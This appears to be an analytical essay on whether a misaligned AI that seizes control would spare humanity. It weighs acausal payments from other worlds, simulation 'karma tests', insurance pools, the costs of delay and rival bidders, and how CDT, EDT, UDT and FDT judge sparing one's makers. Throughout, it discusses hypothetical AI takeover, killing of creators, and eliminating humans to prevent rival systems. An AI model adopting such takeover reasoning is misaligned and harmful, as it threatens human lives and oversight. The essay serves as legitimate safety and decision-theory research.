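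A critical essay from 2026, *What can we say about the cosmic host*, distinguishes norms, which last because several agents expect one another to follow them, from domination, where a stronger party can easily impose a rule. Civilizations that never make contact can form norms only by modelling one another. They must be quite similar to do this, and civilizations with very different minds may model each other badly or use different decision theories. Many may not want to influence strangers at all. The essay's examples include civilizations that hide and ones that shut down most of their activity for billions of years, until the universe is colder and computation is more efficient.

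### A chain of ever stronger agents

An AI might reward others for sparing the weak because it fears, or hopes for, the judgement of someone stronger than itself. Suppose an AI gives up *c* by sparing its makers. It assigns probability *j* to the existence of a stronger judge who will give it a reward *R* for sparing them and nothing otherwise. As in Newcomb's problem, the sacrifice is worth making when *jR* is greater than *c*, with *R* adjusted for the measure of the judge's world.

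The judge also needs a reason to deliver the reward. Suppose that delivering it means giving up something worth *K* to the judge, and that the judge also spares its own makers. If its only motive is a reward from someone stronger still, it will do both only when *jR* is greater than *c* + *K*. Now suppose that every reward in the chain is the same size and that a planet is worth as much to the giver as to the receiver. Then *K* equals *R*, and the condition can never hold, because *j* is at most 1. Paperclippers and other AIs that value every planet equally therefore can't keep the chain going just by handing planets down it.

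The chain can work if the judge gives up less than the receiver gains. On Oesterheld's ladder, for instance, giving up $2 delivers $5. If a reward is worth ten planets to the receiver, and the judge loses three by giving it and one by sparing its own makers, *j* has to be above 0.4. The judge could lose this little if it already has nearly everything it wants and its last few planets are worth little to it. Alternatively, the rewards could grow at every step up the chain. But if *j* is one half, each reward must be more than twice the one below it, and only a chain of enormously rich agents could keep that up for long.

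Suppose every agent knows its rank. The strongest has nobody above it, so its *j* is zero, and it spares no one and gives nothing to anyone. The second strongest can work this out, which makes its own *j* zero, and the same reasoning applies to the third and everyone below. Oesterheld finds the same problem on a ladder where participants know their positions. The first person keeps the $2, the second realises that no gift is coming and also refuses to give, and so on down the ladder. He suggests that people far from the top might do better not to think this through and to assume that those just above them will choose as they do, but a superintelligence would find it hard not to notice the reasoning.

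If the agents don't know their ranks, the strongest has no more reason to refuse than the others. In a chain of ten agents who each consider every rank equally likely, each thinks there is a 90% chance that someone is above it. But an agent may find evidence about its rank. A commenter at Slate Star Codex pointed out that a superintelligence born early in the universe's history has a relatively high chance of being the oldest, and so has less to gain from the bargain. Bostrom notes that some self-interested reasons for following norms may depend on particular kinds of uncertainty that a better-informed successor might not share.

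Updateless agents could keep cooperating even after they learned their ranks, because they follow the policy that looked best before they knew. Agents that committed to cooperating before learning their ranks would do the same. There may also be no strongest agent for the unravelling to start with, since every agent in an infinite collection of worlds could have a stronger one somewhere. Even then, stronger agents matter little if their worlds have very low measure.

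A 2025 proposal, the "karma test", aims to prevent any agent from being certain that it is at the top. Powerful simulators edit the minds and observations of the beings in their simulations, so that even logic and mathematics seem different from what they really are. An AI in one of these simulations believes that it rules everything and would have won in almost any possible world. If it treats weaker agents kindly, the simulators introduce themselves and give it more resources. If it treats weaker agents harshly, the simulators are less generous. They run these tests, and avoid punishing the AI severely, because they may be in a karma test themselves.

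Even if an AI that takes the idea seriously proves that AIs always defeat their makers, it can't rule out a judge, because the simulators could have tampered with the logic in its proof. But the proposal's author concedes that nobody can prove or disprove that they are in a karma test, and is unsure how a superintelligence would assign a probability to it.

### Exploiting an unconditional cooperator

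Soares thinks it is a mistake to expect agents with a sophisticated decision theory to be friendly. He imagines a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. If nothing else exists, a paperclipper defects, as it would against anyone who cooperates no matter what.

Soares thinks humans are likely to be in the rock's position when they release an AI. They might study it, decide that it has a reasonable chance of sharing the universe with them later, and let it out. But if a treacherous AI would have looked the same to them, their decision doesn't depend on what this AI will do, so it gains nothing by repaying them. He thinks humans should get out of the rock's position rather than hope that the universe is full of minds that punish anyone who exploits a rock.

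He grants that such minds could make a difference. In his example, 10% of the players are rocks. The other 90% are judges, who cooperate only with agents that would cooperate with both them and a rock. Under the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, an agent that is kind to rocks averages 3 points. An agent that exploits rocks gets 5 points from each rock but only 1 from each judge, for an average of 1.4. With these payoffs, kindness to rocks scores higher whenever judges outnumber rocks, however many indifferent players there are.

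Soares expects the real population to be very different. He would weight agents by their wealth, measured in the paperclips they can be expected to provide, and he doubts that many wealthy agents object on principle to exploiting rocks. Even if many aliens did object, he thinks they probably couldn't offer enough to make up for half the reachable universe, the share he imagines humans asking for. Friendly agents in other worlds could also support flourishing civilizations with fewer resources where an aligned AI is already in charge. Agents with resources to spare have many other uses for them, and Soares asks why they would spend them on humans rather than giant gold obelisks.

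The objection is weaker when the AI has to give up only one planet, because it then gains much less by exploiting humans. Soares agrees that small concessions are easier to get than large ones, but he still expects humans to get nothing.

He would be wrong only if an exploiter lost more from the judges than it took from its victims. The judges would need to control a lot of resources and be able to tell which AIs exploit the helpless. They would also have to keep rewarding AIs that don't, even though each judge would rather leave this to the others. If a hundred judges reward the same policy and fifty would be enough, any one of them can stop without changing what any AI does. This temptation disappears if the judges reason so similarly that when one stops, most of the others do too. Otherwise, some judges would have to hold the others accountable for stopping.

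It also matters how the wealthy agents became wealthy. If most of the resources across worlds belong to AIs that killed their makers, nearly every agent able to enforce a norm against doing so would have broken it. These AIs might want the strong to spare weaker AIs, since any of them could turn out to be the weaker one, but they have no makers left to protect. Soares could be wrong if many rich civilizations kept control of their AIs, or if many powerful AIs already spare the weak. But it would be circular to argue that AIs will spare the weak by assuming that most powerful AIs already do. Both sides are guessing, since nobody has observed any of these agents.

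### Which weaker agents

Even a large population of wealthy judges would have to agree on whom an AI should spare. Creators are an obvious choice because every AI has some and can easily work out who they were, but the judges' motives don't specifically favor creators. A superintelligence that worries about stronger superintelligences wants the strong to spare weaker AIs. It has no similar interest in the safety of humans or crows, and a rule that covered only superintelligences would require it to give up less. Civilizations that haven't built a superintelligence yet would benefit from a rule that protects creators, but they have little to offer in return, and once they are rich and safe, they no longer need the rule.

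Oesterheld warns against narrowing the rule for one's own benefit. An agent that looks for exclusions in its own favour should expect agents who reason alike to do the same, and some of them will exclude it. If a superintelligence protects only other superintelligences, something more powerful may have set a higher threshold for protection that it doesn't meet. This is a reason to favour a broad norm, at least among agents who reason superrationally.

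A broad norm is hard to define, however. One critic of the karma test asked whether an AI would have to preserve every rock in the universe in case the simulators were crystal-people who hated to see rocks broken, and why it should keep existing agents alive but not create new ones. The proposal's author answered that the AI should be kind to all weaker agents, including octopuses and insects, and that the roughly 10²² stars within reach leave room for everyone. Problems would arise only if some agents wanted the opposite of what others wanted, which the author thought evolution made unlikely. The critic replied that the room soon runs out if "agent" and "existing" can mean almost anything. Beings from worlds where logic works differently may not have evolved at all, so nobody can say what they would want.

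For the people on Earth, this vagueness may matter less than it seems. An AI that leaves the whole planet as it found it spares humans, crows, octopuses and Earth's rocks together, so it satisfies many possible judges while giving up only one planet. But to satisfy a judge that wanted every rock in the universe preserved, the AI would have to give up nearly everything.

Other judges might want the AI to intervene on Earth. *What can we say about the cosmic host* lists norms that cooperative civilizations might share, including one to prioritize reducing extreme suffering. An AI that followed this norm might not let humans and wild animals go on living as they do now.

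The critic of the karma test suggested beginning with the humans and AIs that won control in the Everett branches that have split off since the release of ChatGPT, a small group whose members would all see it as a natural place to start. They would make deals with one another first, and their coalition could then approach agents from more distant branches and eventually from worlds with different logic. The earliest deals would involve people who care about humans in particular, as in Matolcsi's scheme. Complete strangers would come last because their wishes are the hardest to guess.

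## What sparing costs and what payers can offer

A payer who wants an AI to spare its makers has to offer more than the AI gives up. Suppose the AI's utility is linear in resources, so that it values its last star as much as its first, and suppose the payers predict its behaviour perfectly. Sparing its makers is then worthwhile when

(measure of payer worlds) × (share paid) > (measure of AI-ruled worlds) × (share that sparing costs).

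Each share is a fraction of the reachable universe, meaning all the matter that a civilization starting from one planet could ever get to. For simplicity, suppose that total is the same everywhere.

Suppose the payers' worlds have a measure of 0.1, the AI-ruled worlds have a measure of 0.9, and sparing takes one part in 100 million of what the AI owns. The payers must then give more than nine parts in 100 million of what they own, because there are nine AI-ruled worlds for every payer world. If they predict imperfectly, the value of what they give is multiplied by their sensitivity, so with a sensitivity of one half they must give more than 18 parts in 100 million.

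Matolcsi thinks enough people care about their friends and families that payers could quite easily offer one part in ten million. That equals ten parts in 100 million, barely more than the nine needed in this example. If everyone alive today got an equal share of the universe, about 720 people could provide the nine parts by giving up their entire shares.

Payers cannot give more than they own, so if they have a measure of 0.1 and AI-ruled universes have 0.9, they can get at most a ninth of each AI-ruled universe. One commenter on Matolcsi's essay compared this to Alice and Bob settling a possible fight over a pie. If Bob has only a small chance of winning, he can expect a share roughly equal to that chance. The commenter saw no reason why humanity's share should be big enough to keep people alive for a billion years rather than one. Whether it is big enough depends on how much the AI gives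 up by sparing them.

### Planets, delay and rivals

The planet itself is a tiny part of what a superintelligence could use, since Soares puts even a whole star system at about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe. If the superintelligence gave up only a star system by sparing its creators, nine star systems from each payer world would be enough to match the loss.

The AI would lose far more through delay. An AI in a hurry might turn the whole Earth into factories for space probes, making it uninhabitable. If it leaves room for people, it starts spreading into space later, and the expansion of the universe will have carried some galaxies out of reach by then. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that a year's delay loses three galaxies, or about one part in 5 billion of what is reachable. Ten planets would not come close to making up for that loss.

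The loss is greater if aliens are expanding towards us and will take whatever the AI reaches too late. Matolcsi argues that the nearest such aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, since otherwise they would already have conquered Earth, and concludes that the loss from a year's delay is at most one part in 100 million. This figure is rough. If aliens at that distance surrounded us and both sides expanded at almost the speed of light, they would meet about 50 million light years from Earth. A year's delay would bring the meeting point half a light year closer, reducing the distance the AI covers by one part in 100 million and the volume by about three parts in 100 million.

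| What sparing costs the AI | Share of the reachable universe | What payers must exceed, with measures of 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One star system | 10⁻²⁴ | 9 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| A month's delay, no aliens | 1 in 60 billion | about 1 in 7 billion |
| A year's delay, no aliens | 1 in 5 billion | about 1 in 560 million |
| A year's delay, with aliens (Matolcsi's upper figure) | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 11 million |

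Nobody knows how long the delay would be. A commenter on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* guessed that it would be closer to a month than a year, and that killing humans would gain an AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Matolcsi adds that a sensible AI would take time to think before launching probes it might lose control of. It could build its factories on Mars in the meantime, in which case sparing people might hardly delay it. But one of his critics thought an AI would lose a significant part of the future if it couldn't turn its home planet into an ideal base. Delay would also matter more than the table shows to an AI that cares more about the near future than the distant future.

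Most of this loss comes in the first months or years, before the AI has much industry elsewhere. Later, it would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth its sunlight. Some commenters therefore looked for ways to clear people from the Earth at first. One suggested moving everyone to a space station weighing a trillion tons and giving them a rebuilt planet a few thousand years later. Another expected the AI to scan people's brains and revive them afterwards. That would take far fewer resources, but the people on Earth would die, and Matolcsi offers only two planets for digital copies.

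If an AI spares people, they might build a competing superintelligence. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that it would be much easier to take humans apart for raw materials than to monitor them closely enough to rule this out. If sparing people raised the AI's chance of losing everything by even one in a million, the expected loss would be a millionth of the reachable universe, which is 100 times Matolcsi's upper figure for a year's delay. The payers in the example would then have to give more than nine parts in a million.

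Matolcsi's terms allow the AI to stop anyone from building another dangerous AI, but it would have to enforce this ban without killing people. An AI with overwhelming industrial and military superiority could presumably do so quite reliably, but one that has only just taken over may not be able to.

### Deaths during the takeover

An AI has much more to gain from violence before its victory is secure. Suppose an attack would raise its chance of taking over by one percentage point. To an AI with linear utility, that is worth a hundredth of the reachable universe, or a million times Matolcsi's upper figure for a year's delay. With measures of 0.1 for the payers and 0.9 for the AI, the payers would have to give up more than 9% of their resources to prevent the attack. Payments of one part in ten million could discourage only killing that hardly helps the AI win.

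But Matolcsi doubts that hunting down everyone in Argentina would be an important step in taking over the world. An AI that had won by killing a billion people would still gain from accepting a modest offer in return for sparing the rest.

This fits the view Ryan Greenblatt defended in September 2025 in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He expected large fractions of humanity to die if misaligned AIs took over but thought literal extinction was unlikely. He called the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He also thought moderate disagreements about the numbers, such as whether to expect 25% or 90% of people to die, shouldn't change what most people do.

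Other estimates vary widely. The commenter who guessed at a month's delay put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%. A later response to Greenblatt's notes put the expected share of people killed, given a takeover, at around 89%. It also suggested that some misaligned AIs might not decide whether to spare humans by counting the galaxies they would lose. Some might learn something from a high-energy physics experiment that upset their picture of the world, and start killing people even if doing so badly harmed their own interests. No payment would stop such an AI. All of these numbers are personal judgements, and acausal payment is only one of the considerations behind them.

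### Paying with the AI's own resources

Payers can compensate an AI for small concessions much more easily than for large ones, but they need resources that don't come from the concession itself. In a dialogue by Soares, someone proposes that humans get half the universe from a paperclipper by promising to reward it later. Once humans have their half, they will run many copies of the AI and reward those that hand over half the universe. Soares supposes that the reward is 1% of the universe. The AI then scores 1 if it keeps everything and 0.51 if it hands over half and gets the reward. It therefore keeps everything, and humans never get the resources they meant to use for the reward.

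Running more copies doesn't help, because the total reward still comes out of the half the AI gave up. Even if humans returned their entire half, the AI would gain nothing overall. The plan would fail for the same reason if humans asked for a single planet and offered part of that planet in return.

Matolcsi agrees with Soares about this. In his own scheme, the payment comes from worlds where humans solved alignment, so the AI never had a chance to take those resources for itself. This makes a deal possible, but half the universe is still too expensive. If the payers' worlds had measure 0.1 and the AI-ruled worlds had measure 0.9, each payer world would have to give more than 4.5 times everything it owned. Payers could buy half of every AI-ruled universe only if their worlds had more than half as much measure as the AI-ruled ones, and even then they might have to spend nearly everything.

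Soares initially missed how little Matolcsi was asking for. He objected that if humanity survived in only one branch in a billion, the survivors couldn't offer enough, even if they simulated the AI a trillion times. Another commenter pointed out that the AI would keep nearly all of its universe. They suggested a deal in which it gives up less than one part in 100 million and gets one part in a million elsewhere, assuming the two groups of worlds have equal measure. Soares corrected his comment and agreed that asking for only one planet made the deal worthwhile. He still thought success might be too rare for the survivors to offer enough even for a planet.

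### How many branches succeed

Soares suspects that whether humanity solves alignment is already heavily determined, and that we don't know which way. Our uncertainty may be mostly about facts that are the same in every Everett branch that splits off from now, such as how hard alignment is. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to infer from a 20% chance of success that humanity succeeds in 20% of those branches.

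If humanity is on course to fail, it could still succeed in branches where enough lucky quantum events occur. If success takes 75 such events, each with even odds, the successful branches have 2⁻⁷⁵ of the original measure, or about one part in 4 × 10²². Soares chose 75 because he thought survivors that rare would struggle to trade for even one star for humans in the failed branches, even if they offered all their matter. The threshold is approximate, and his other figure of 10⁻²⁴ for a star system would put it closer to 2⁻⁸⁰.

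Matolcsi thought 2⁻⁷⁵ was far too low. He thought chance could affect the outcome in many ways, even over five years. For instance, a nuclear attack on Taiwan might halt the development of computer chips and give people more time to solve alignment. He also didn't see why the branches had to split off now rather than 200 years ago. The payers only need to come from a civilization similar enough to ours that someone there would think of the same proposal.

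Part of the disagreement was a misunderstanding. Matolcsi took Soares's phrase "last minute" literally, but Soares explained that he meant whatever moment Matolcsi thought was relevant. At one extreme, people have already heard the AI's self-replicating factories coming towards them, and versions of those people who survive are extraordinarily rare. At the other extreme are branches that split off 50 years ago. Chance affects which people come to exist, so Soares thought that 75 lucky events over that period could very likely save humanity. He did not know where the points of no return lay, except that they were probably less than decades away.

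Payers from earlier branches are more common, but they have less reason to care about us in particular. They may feel closer to people who nearly died in their own recent past than to us. They also have many more failed populations to help.

Matolcsi's main reply was about the value of Soares's own work on AI safety. Whether a particular person is conceived depends on small chance events. If all the chance events of the past 50 years together could change the probability of success by at most 2⁻⁷⁵, then no researcher's existence could change it by more than that. Someone who believed this should stop working on AI safety and buy bed nets to protect people from malaria.

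Another commenter put numbers on this by supposing that Soares is 35 and that a takeover would be one in 10 billion more likely if he had never existed. About one bit of quantum randomness could have determined whether he existed, so a single bit can change the risk by at least one in 10 billion. For branches that split off only ten years ago, the commenter supposed that about ten bits could spare him an illness and give him another week of work. If his career lasts 20 years, that week reduces the risk by about one in 10 trillion, which is still billions of times greater than 2⁻⁷⁵. The commenter admitted that the argument was messy because it averages over different possibilities about how hard alignment is.

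The averaging is the main weakness of the reply. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is easy and 99% of branches succeed, and a 50% chance that it is hard and only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of them do. Someone who doesn't know which is true should put the chance of success at almost 50%, and could reasonably spend their career trying to improve it. But an AI that has taken over can infer with 99% confidence that alignment was hard, and therefore that hardly anyone in nearby branches survived to pay it.

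Soares replied that he works on AI safety because of the worlds where his choices matter, even if other worlds are beyond saving. He said he meant 2⁻⁷⁵ only as the point at which survivors no longer have enough to offer for a star, not as an estimate of humanity's chances. His best guess was that, if Earth is utterly doomed, saving it now would take more than 75 lucky events, though he hadn't thought about this in detail.

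Even much better odds than 2⁻⁷⁵ might not be enough. If one branch in 10 billion succeeds, the survivors can easily buy every failed branch a star, but spending everything they had would buy only one part in 10 billion of each AI-ruled universe. That would cover the table's figure for a month's delay but not for a year's. Matolcsi acknowledged that at such odds it becomes hard to pay an AI to keep people physically alive. His argument works only if success is much more common than this or other payers help.

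### An insurance pool

Those other payers could be alien civilizations that also built AI without knowing whether they would keep control of it. Each would agree in advance that if it kept control, it would pay the AIs of those that lost it. The agreement would cover only civilizations that would have paid if they had kept control. A commenter on Matolcsi's essay suggested this arrangement.

The commenter's example has three planets with equal measure, each with an independent 50% chance that AI takes over. The inhabitants of each would give up to a thousandth of their future resources to avoid being killed. Without a deal, each planet's inhabitants have a 50% chance of being killed. With a deal, they are killed only if AI takes over all three planets, a one-in-eight chance. If only one planet avoids takeover, its inhabitants can compensate the AIs on the other two as long as sparing their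 creators takes less than one part in 2,000 of each AI's resources.

For the real universe, the commenter conservatively guessed that evolved life controls 1% of all resources, weighted by measure, and would spend a millionth of its share on saving others. That is one part in 100 million of all resources. If AIs control everything else, this exceeds Matolcsi's upper figure for a year's delay by only about 1%.

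Soares objected that the members of such a pool would probably fail together, because if alignment is too hard for civilizations like ours, most of them will fail. He thought that pooling with them might be little better than pooling with all the human branches that have split off in the past 12,000 years. And if only a few members succeed, each of them has to give up a lot of resources to cover a great many others.

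The commenter replied that failures wouldn't be that closely correlated. Even in the worst tenth of the cases, more than one in 1,000 similar civilizations should keep control. A rate of one in 1,000 would mean 999 failures for every success. To cover a cost of one part in 100 million for each failure, a successful civilization would have to pay about one part in 100,000 of what it owned, which some civilizations might accept.

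In a similar calculation, Soares supposes that a thousandth of civilizations succeed, that each spends a millionth of its resources, and that distance, transaction costs and competition from other offers reduce what AIs receive by a factor of 1,000. This leaves one part in a trillion for each failed civilization, which is a huge number of stars but only about a 17th of what the AI loses from a month's delay in the table. The factor of 1,000 is just an illustration, but whether the AI gets enough to keep people physically alive depends on it.

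Soares also thought that competent civilizations would refuse to join with us, just as people don't share cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. The commenter answered that a ten-year-old who hasn't started smoking would want the policy, and so would others of the same age. Soares replied that a civilization able to find out its own chances would be suspicious of a contract that became void if it read the small print. The pool therefore depends on members who will contribute even after they learn they were never in much danger.

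A competent civilization may also have better uses for its insurance budget. Soares imagined a civilization where a small group of rogues might launch an AI before it was safe. The civilization could work out what that AI would want and offer to pay it directly. It would probably know much more about this AI than about the AIs of distant aliens, and it would be protecting its own people. Instead of paying any AI, it could also recreate people who had died elsewhere.

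Matolcsi also wanted the pool to insure against living in a small universe. Civilizations that turned out to have plenty of space would pay for those with less. A tiny share of a vast universe could then pay for all the matter that an AI could reach in a small one. Another commenter doubted that the saving would be so large, because payers would still owe more for worlds with greater measure.

Someone else in the discussion gave a 30% chance that some kind of insurance would save humanity to a substantial extent, assuming that nothing that took fewer resources had already done so, but gave no detailed calculation. The chance depends mostly on how closely failures are correlated, and there are no observed cases to estimate that from.

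### Rival bids

A paperclipper might also get offers from agents other than the payers who want humans spared. Soares imagined an AI that makes staples and offers to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclipper turns its own last planet into staples. If the staple maker's world also has more measure than the worlds of the human payers, its offer may be better than theirs.

Matolcsi thinks such rivals would have trouble outbidding humans for Earth, because an AI with linear utility would never give ten planets for one if the worlds had equal measure. Two AIs could still gain from other deals, such as making objects that are both paperclips and corkscrews, but those deals wouldn't give either AI a particular interest in Earth.

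An offer from a rival can still make Earth more expensive. If the paperclipper can get two planets elsewhere for each one it fills with staples, leaving Earth alone means giving up two planets' worth of paperclips instead of one. Human payers then have to offer more than two, and pay twice as much for any delay. But the staple maker has no reason to prefer Earth to any of the paperclipper's billions of other planets. Its demand will probably run out before the paperclipper's supply does, in which case the price of Earth needn't rise.

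A rival that wants something done to humans is more dangerous. One commenter considered aliens who would give a huge fraction of their resources to perform rituals on a civilization like ours, and who might outbid friendlier payers. The commenter thought this unlikely and noted that if digital copies were enough, the AI could satisfy both sides by copying the same person for each. It can't do that with people physically alive on Earth.

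Soares expected these costs to add up, and he suspected that the surviving branches of humanity, if they could pay at all, would have to give almost everything they had. But he didn't calculate how much rivals would add to the price, and Matolcsi didn't calculate how rarely rivals would appear.

### Sale to local aliens

Matolcsi eventually offered Soares a bet on which of them a panel of judges would agree with. They never made the bet, because while they were working out the terms, Soares dropped his objection that payers couldn't pick out the AIs that really existed. He also conceded that his earlier arguments had wrongly implied that hardly any aliens would pay out of contractual obligation.

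But Soares still thought the scheme amounted to selling humans to nearby aliens. In one version of Matolcsi's plan, the payers secretly watch a young AI in their own part of the universe and give it two stars if it leaves one to its makers. Soares pointed out that they could introduce themselves, buy the makers for one star, and give the AI a second star as a bonus. The result would be the same without deception, as long as the AI expected such buyers and had kept something to sell.

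If we think of this as a sale, some aliens might buy humans because of an insurance agreement, others out of kindness, and others for purposes of their own. Soares therefore expected the outcome to be weird rather than nice. He noted that most people who imagine saving alien civilizations don't first check whether those aliens would have done the same for them, and he took this as evidence that such rescues come more from the rescuer's values than from a binding trade.

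The comparison leaves out two things that matter to people on Earth. First, an AI can sell brain scans instead of keeping people alive, which avoids nearly all the cost of delay. One commenter thought that running the scanned people later would cost far less than 10⁻²⁵ of the universe. Aliens who are satisfied with a copy have no reason to pay millions of billions of times more for the original people, so only buyers who care about physical survival would do so. Second, those buyers would have to make their wishes predictable before the AI started killing people.

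Second, there may be no aliens within reach. An AI could discover this only after exploring a large part of the universe. It could then no longer hope to sell anything to aliens, but payers in other branches could still reward it for leaving people alive. Matolcsi wanted to keep his original scheme partly for this case.

### Control won elsewhere

No version of the deal increases the total resources that humans and their allies control across all worlds, because every planet that payers give to an AI is one they could have used themselves. One commenter therefore described trade as a possible multiplier on humanity's success. Trade lets people who control one world affect what happens in others, but it doesn't make success more likely anywhere. If someone values worlds only by how much of the universe humans control, the possibility of trade never turns a worse outcome into a better one.

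Matolcsi agreed that preventing a takeover was more important than working out the details of the trade, but he did not accept that this made the trade irrelevant to whether people would die.

Success at alignment in more worlds also reduces how much each payer world must give up to rescue the others. If successful worlds have a measure of 0.1 and AI-ruled worlds 0.9, each payer world has to cover nine AI-ruled worlds. If the measure of successful worlds doubled to 0.2, each would have to cover only four. If nobody who cared about humans had kept control of an AI anywhere, there would be nothing to offer an AI in return for sparing them.

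## Which decision theories make sparing rational

Agents in other worlds cannot influence an AI that ignores benefits it does not cause, however many planets they offer. A simplified case shows how the main decision theories differ on this point. A paperclipper has taken over its world and is certain that it isn't in a simulation. If it spares its makers, it gives up one planet. In another world of equal measure, humans solved alignment. They predict without error whether the paperclipper spares its makers, and they fill ten planets with paperclips if it does and none if it kills them. The paperclipper values every planet of paperclips equally, wherever it is.

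This case has two versions. In the two-world version, both worlds exist, like two Everett branches or two distant regions of the same universe. In the one-world version, a chance event with even odds decided whether humans or the paperclipper would control the only world. The paperclipper knows that it won control, so no successful humans exist to reward it.

The table shows how many planets each theory counts as the gain from sparing instead of killing.

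| Theory | Two-world version | One-world version |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | −1: kills | −1: kills |
| EDT | 10 − 1 = 9: spares | −1: kills |
| UDT | 10 − 1 = 9: spares | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5: spares |
| FDT | 9: spares, if the prediction depends on its decision procedure | 4.5: spares, on the same condition |

A CDT agent reasons that the humans will either fill the ten planets or not, and that nothing it does can affect this. Either way, sparing its makers leaves it with one planet fewer. It therefore kills them, even though it knows that the humans never predict wrongly and so won't fill the planets.

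An EDT agent asks what it should expect if it learns that it has spared its makers. In the two-world version, it should expect ten planets of paperclips, compared with none if it learns that it has killed them. Sparing them is rational even if the prediction is imperfect, as long as its sensitivity is above 0.1. In the one-world version, the agent already knows that nobody will reward it, so sparing its makers just loses a planet.

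A UDT agent compares policies as if it did not yet know who would win. A policy of sparing its makers has an even chance of gaining ten planets or losing one, for an average gain of 4.5. Whether the other world exists or only might have existed makes little difference, because the calculation uses the same two numbers. If *p* is the starting probability that humans win, sparing is the better policy when 10*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/11. This is the same threshold as in Matolcsi's simulation scheme, although this paperclipper knows it isn't in a simulation.

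EDT favours sparing in the two-world version only if the paperclipper doesn't already know whether the humans pay. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) discusses a version of Newcomb's problem, devised by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, in which both boxes are transparent. An EDT agent who can see the million takes both boxes, because leaving the thousand behind would give it no new evidence about the million. The predictor foresees this and leaves the million-dollar box empty, so EDT agents usually get a thousand dollars. A paperclipper can't look into the other world, but a superintelligence might work out what the humans there do without first settling its own choice. Its choice would then give it no further evidence about them, so it would keep the planet, and humans who predicted this would pay nothing.

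### How FDT reaches its verdict

FDT treats a decision as the output of a procedure, much as 56 is the output of multiplying 7 by 8. In the worked case, that output determines both what the paperclipper does to its makers and what the humans in the other world predict, because they predict by working through the same procedure.

An FDT agent first supposes that its decision procedure outputs "spare". Its makers live, the humans predict this, and they fill ten planets with paperclips. It then supposes that the procedure outputs "kill", in which case it keeps its own planet and the humans make no paperclips for it. The first outcome is better by nine planets, so the agent spares its makers. A CDT agent also compares the two options, but it varies only its own physical act and holds the prediction fixed.

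FDT can disagree with EDT when the payers rely only on a correlation. Suppose the humans never study the paperclipper's reasoning, but pay every AI trained on a lot of moral philosophy because they have noticed that such AIs usually spare their makers. An FDT agent kills its makers, because the payment depends on its training and not on what its procedure outputs. An EDT agent that doesn't know how it was trained might spare them, since sparing would be evidence that it had the right training. If it does know, its choice gives it no further evidence about the payment, and it kills them too. Defenders of EDT often argue that realistic agents know this sort of thing about themselves, so the two theories would seldom disagree in practice.

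FDT's main weakness is that nobody has defined what it means to suppose that a decision procedure gives a different output. If the procedure in fact outputs "kill", then supposing that it outputs "spare" is like supposing that 7 × 8 is 54. We would have to know which other facts change with it. Claims about what would follow from such a supposition are called logical counterfactuals, and Soares, who helped develop FDT, acknowledges that there is still no full account of them.

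Under functional decision theory (FDT), the case for sparing requires that the prediction made by agents in other worlds depend on the paperclipper's decision procedure. If those agents run an exact copy of the procedure, the prediction clearly does depend on it, because the copy's output changes along with the original's. But they might use a rough model that leaves out most of the AI's reasoning, or a general theorem about AIs of its type. It is unclear whether the theorem would have been different if this particular AI had decided differently. One FDT agent might conclude that the prediction depends on its procedure and spare its makers, while another in the same situation concludes that it doesn't and kills them. An agent using evidential decision theory (EDT) avoids this question and only needs to estimate how strongly the prediction correlates with its decision.

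### Counterfactual mugging

The one-world version has the same structure as a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the player $10,000, but only if the player would have handed over $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor now asks for the $100.

Before the toss, a player who will pay if the coin lands tails can expect to gain $4,950 on average, which is half of $10,000 minus half of $100. After the coin lands tails, paying only loses the player $100. The paperclipper is like a player who has seen tails, except that it gives up a planet instead of money.

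*Decision Theory is multifaceted*, an essay on how much such problems leave unstated, argues that it isn't obvious which of these two viewpoints is right. A commenter on the essay doubted that anyone should pay until they thought of a symmetrical version, the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma. The predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and gives the player $10,000 if they would have paid had it landed the other way. However the coin lands, a player who always pays gains $9,900, and one who refuses after seeing it gets nothing.

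The essay's author replied that a player who sees heads would do even better to refuse, provided they would have paid on tails, because they would then collect the full $10,000. The commenter answered that someone who refuses because they have seen the coin can't do this, since they would have refused on tails for the same reason.

This argument supports paying in the symmetrical game, where updateless players end up richer whatever happens. It gives much less support to sparing in the one-world version. There, a paperclipper that wins and kills its makers has one more planet than one that wins and spares them, and it is worse off only in a history that didn't happen.

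The commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* who cared only about the real world would give such a history no weight. They used Parfit's hitchhiker to explain why someone like this might still want to bind their later self. In this case, a driver will take a stranded traveller from the desert to town only if the traveller will pay at a cash machine on arrival. The traveller wants to be someone who will pay while they are in the desert, but would be better off keeping the money once they reach the cash machine. The commenter didn't find this puzzling, because the two selves are in different positions and have different incentives. They saw no separate reason to accept rules that make a person stick to an earlier plan.

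Their critic thought that wanting to override a later self would make more sense if people's values changed as they learned more, so that they cared only about the worlds they could still be in. But the critic found this an odd way to be altruistic.

Parfit's hitchhiker gets a ride before having to pay. In the one-world version, the paperclipper never gets anything in return for giving up its planet, so someone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay could still think the paperclipper should keep the planet.

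### Binding and starting points

An agent that could bind itself in advance would not need updateless reasoning to spare its makers. Before the chance event, even an EDT agent would gain by making itself unable to kill them later, provided it thought the odds were even. In 2004, Adam Elga (whose paper on deterrence anticipated Nelson's scheme), Frank Arntzenius and John Hawthorne argued from cases like this that when rational agents do badly only because they can't bind themselves, that inability is at fault, not their decision theory.

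Meacham calls this the Binding Principle and rejects it. Giving an agent the power to bind itself adds new options and so changes the problem, and showing that a theory's followers would have done well in a different problem does not defend the theory. He also shows that an agent can avoid these losses without any power to bind itself by following a rule he calls committal decision theory, under which it does whatever it would have bound itself to do, judged by its initial beliefs and goals.

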